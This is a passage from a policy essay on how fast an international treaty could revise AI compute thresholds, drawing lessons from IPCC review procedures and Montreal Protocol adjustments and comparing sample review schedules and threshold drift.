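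Governments do not always review drafts carefully, even when they have time. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, reported that the glacier affair had also exposed weaknesses in the government's internal review of IPCC drafts. An eight-week review achieves little if a government has nobody qualified to read the draft. A small state would probably benefit more from fixed dates known years ahead, a draft of 20 or 30 pages and money for a technical adviser than from four extra weeks.

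Merging two of the three comment rounds would save more time than trimming each, and the IPCC already does this for its synthesis reports. Experts and governments review the first full draft together, and governments then receive the revised text eight weeks before the session. This removes the initial expert-only review, which lets authors fix technical mistakes before officials see the text and form positions on it. That early check matters less for a threshold review with standing authors and a known method.

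### What line-by-line approval changes

The approval session took one of the 147 weeks, so shortening it would save almost nothing. Dropping it would save more, because authors would no longer have to prepare for it or wait for it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how approval changes the text.

Governments made their most disputed cuts in April 2014, when they met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary on limiting climate change. They removed figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income after several governments objected, partly because the groups might reappear in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He said they would approve the passage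 only when nothing in it made any government uncomfortable.

Other authors, including Navroz Dubash, were less ready to call this political interference with science, because sorting countries by income also has political implications. The figures stayed in the underlying report, where anyone could find them, but they lost the governments' endorsement.

Once governments have approved a text, none of them can dismiss it as merely the view of some scientists. Defenders of approval usually go further and say it binds governments to whatever text survives, but it did not bind the United States to the 1.5°C findings. Consensus also has a drawback, however. It favours deletion, because every government must agree to keep a sentence and any one of them can block it by continuing to object.

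A threshold review would be less exposed to this than a report on climate policy, because its main finding is a number with a range, and governments can't delete part of a number. They might well delete a table of the companies whose models fell just below the old threshold, or soften a sentence about whose laboratories had found the savings. The authors could keep such material in the chapters and submit for approval only the estimate, its range and the main reasons behind it. Governments in Incheon needed six days for a summary planned at ten pages, so three days should be enough for three pages if governments dispute only what is in them.

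### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Governments can also keep control of the decision without approving the science line by line or requiring consensus. They do this through "adjustments" under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology every four years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel is the closest to a body reviewing compute thresholds. It reports on how fast industry could give up a chemical and what could replace it. Governments can ask it for extra studies, but they negotiate only the limits on chemicals, not the panel's text.

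UNEP's *Article 2*, the part of the treaty text that contains the limits, sets out the procedure. A government that wants a change must have its proposal circulated at least six months before the yearly meeting of the parties. The parties then have to make every effort to reach consensus. If they exhaust those efforts, they can vote as a last resort, and a proposal passes if it wins:

- two-thirds of the parties present and voting;
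- a majority of the developing countries among them;
- a majority of the other countries among them.

The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it, and it takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties unless the decision sets another date. Bringing a new chemical under control requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

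The difference in speed is large. The table lists four adjustments and, in the last row, an amendment that added a new group of chemicals. The 1990 dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the 1995 dates from the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the 2007 dates from *Protocol van Montreal betreffende stoffen die de ozonlaag afbreken* (2008) in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, the 2018 dates from the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), and the amendment's dates from the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024).

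| Change | Adopted | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8.3 |
| Adjustment | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8.0 |
| Adjustment | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 7.8 |
| Adjustment | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 7.4 |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26.5 |

Even those 26.5 months understate the delay, because the amendment then applied only to countries that had ratified it. By September 2007, almost eight years after governments adopted the Beijing Amendment, 132 of the protocol's 191 parties had ratified it, according to IISD's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

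The same report describes how governments negotiated the 2007 adjustment for HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigeration and foam as temporary replacements for more damaging ones. Under the old schedule, developed countries had to give them up by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. The technology panel recommended a faster schedule, and governments had six proposals to consider, from Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius, the United States, Argentina with Brazil, and a group of three European countries.

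An open group discussed the proposals at the start of the week, then a smaller closed group met until Friday. Developed countries mostly wanted an early freeze, while some developing countries wanted smaller cuts. The countries settled on a late baseline, the average of 2009 and 2010, in exchange for larger cuts afterwards. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* brought both end dates forward by ten years, apart from small allowances for servicing old equipment. Developing countries had to make cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. In return, the decision provided for "stable and sufficient" money to cover their agreed extra costs of complying.

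Governments reached that agreement without a vote. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a government that could be outvoted has a reason to bargain, but the negotiating record doesn't show whether it did. The funding clearly mattered, because developing countries raised it throughout the week and Brazil and Argentina wanted it legally linked to the cuts. A compute treaty would need a comparable incentive.

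For AI thresholds, the voting rule is more useful than the timetable. Six months' notice and nearly eight months to take effect add up to about 14 months. With a halving time of eight months, a threshold drifts by a factor of 3.4 in that period. Ozone negotiators could accept the delay because the first new HCFC cut was not due until 2010. They have also used the procedure sparingly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings that agreed adjustments between 1990 and 2018, with gaps of eight and then eleven years. Not every adjustment tightens the rules, and the 2018 one added permitted uses, including fire protection equipment and the manufacture of rocket engines.

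A vote that binds the countries that lose it also needs a rule for how votes are counted. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave large users considerable power. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. A compute treaty that weighted votes by computing power would probably let one or two countries block any change. With one vote per country, states with no large developers could outvote those that have them, and the outvoted states might then leave the treaty. The double majority worked for ozone partly because many countries on both sides made or used the chemicals, which is not true of the largest AI models.

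### A review of six months

The schedule below uses the floors from the table at the start. It is an illustration, and each length is open to argument.

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Standing authors update the measurements and write a draft |
| 6–9 | Experts and governments comment on the draft |
| 10–13 | Authors answer the comments and write a second draft; evidence closes at the end of week 12 |
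| 14–19 | Experts and governments comment on the second draft and the summary |
| 20–22 | Authors revise both |
| 23–24 | Governments read the final text |
| 25 | Three-day approval session |
| 26 | Governments choose the threshold and announce it |

Experts comment in both rounds, so they see every piece of evidence at least once, unlike on the 1.5°C report. Delegations also have two weeks to read the text, so none receives a new one the night before the session, as happened in Incheon.

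Fourteen weeks pass between the evidence cutoff and the announcement. If developers then get 60 days' notice, the wait that the US Congress settled on for computer exports, the total delay is 5.2 months. The week for choosing the threshold is the least realistic entry. It is long enough only if governments have already agreed what the threshold is for and negotiate the threshold during the review instead of afterwards.

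### A review of ten weeks

The second illustration follows the rules for technical papers, with one essential change. Those rules exclude evidence from after the last full report, but here the authors may add new measurements made with a method that governments have already accepted.

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the start | A permanent team keeps the measurements current and has a draft ready; evidence closes |
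| 1–4 | Experts and governments comment on the draft |
| 5 | Authors answer the comments and revise |
| 6–9 | Governments comment on the revised paper |
| 10 | Authors finish the paper with the Bureau, which can record objections in footnotes, and publish the new threshold |

The schedule has no approval session and allows only one week to answer comments. That week is very tight, and after the glacier affair it is the obvious weak point. It could be enough for a 20-page paper that repeats a known calculation, but not for one that assesses whether the method still works. The schedule also depends on the new threshold following directly from the calculation. If governments had to choose the threshold separately, they would need more time.

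With the same 60 days' notice, a ten-week review has a delay of 4.3 months, only about a month less than the six-month review. It has to close its evidence before it starts, because outside experts comment only once, while the six-month review can accept evidence until week 12. The advantage of the ten-week review is that it takes much less work. If reviews are repeated every half-year, it leaves 16 weeks free each time, while the six-month review runs continuously.

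The next table shows the drift just before each threshold is replaced, for four halving times. The shortest, 3.6 months, corresponds to Ho's guess of tenfold progress a year.

| Review | Repeated | 3.6 months | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Yearly | 27 | 11 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Six months | Half-yearly | 8.6 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Ten weeks | Yearly | 23 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
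| Ten weeks | Half-yearly | 7.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

At a halving time of eight months, drift under a yearly review of either kind slightly exceeds a tolerated limit of 4, but a review every ten months would keep it within that limit. Going from yearly to half-yearly reviews reduces drift far more than going from six months to ten weeks. If Ho is right, none of the four comes close to a drift of 4. Giving developers the Montreal Protocol's six months' notice instead of 60 days would raise the first figure in the eight-month column from 4.4 to 6.3.

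### If governments block the decision

All of these figures assume that governments decide on time. If they fail to agree at the end of a six-month review and adopt a new threshold only after the next one, then with a halving time of eight months, the drift reaches 12.5 under yearly reviews before the old threshold is replaced, but only 4.4 under half-yearly reviews, because fresh evidence and another chance to decide come sooner. Frequent reviews limit the drift from a single failure, but they do little against a government that objects every time. A deadlock as long as the one over the IPCC's current timetable, nearly three years, would multiply the drift by about 21.

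One advantage of the ten-week review is that an objection is recorded in a footnote and doesn't stop the paper from being published. But if changing the threshold itself requires consensus, a government can let the paper through and still block the change.

The treaty could let a proposed threshold take effect unless governments overturn it, as the EU already does with changes to its compute threshold. A government that wanted delay would then have to assemble a majority against the proposal instead of withholding its consent. But a badly chosen threshold could take effect just as easily as a good one, as happened with the US export limit of 190,000 MTOPS. The body that drafts the proposals would also gain a great deal of power, so governments would fight harder over appointments to it than they do over IPCC authors.

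A formula agreed in advance removes the yearly decision. Under the HCFC schedule, for example, the cuts for 2015, 2020 and 2025 would have applied even if every later meeting had failed. For compute, governments could write into the treaty that the threshold halves every eight months until they agree on something else. If they then miss one yearly decision and the true halving time is five months, the threshold ends the year 1.9 times too high, compared with 5.3 times without the formula. If the true halving time is 14 months, the threshold ends the year 1.6 times too low. After three years, those errors grow to about 6 and 4, so a formula can cover one or two missed decisions but cannot replace the reviews. Governments would also have to decide beforehand whether the threshold should fall with the compute needed for a fixed capability or rise with the compute used to train the largest models.

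Neither of these would deal with a sudden jump in efficiency between reviews. Governments would need an emergency revision for that. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have called special meetings when an ordinary one ended in deadlock. After they failed to agree in November 2003 on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, they met again four months later and settled the matter for one year. They failed again in November 2004 and held another special meeting seven months later.

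A compute treaty could move faster by letting a small committee, like the one the InterAcademy Council recommended for the IPCC, open a ten-week review without waiting for a session. Detecting the jump would take two or three months, the review a little over two, and the notice period another two, so a new threshold would apply six or seven months after the jump. The committee could shorten this by imposing a temporary threshold at once. But Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations often raised false alarms in simulations, and a developer that cancelled a training run because of one would have good reason to complain. A temporary threshold should therefore expire after a few months unless governments confirm it. A government could block the confirmation, but it would have to defend returning to a threshold that the latest evidence contradicts.
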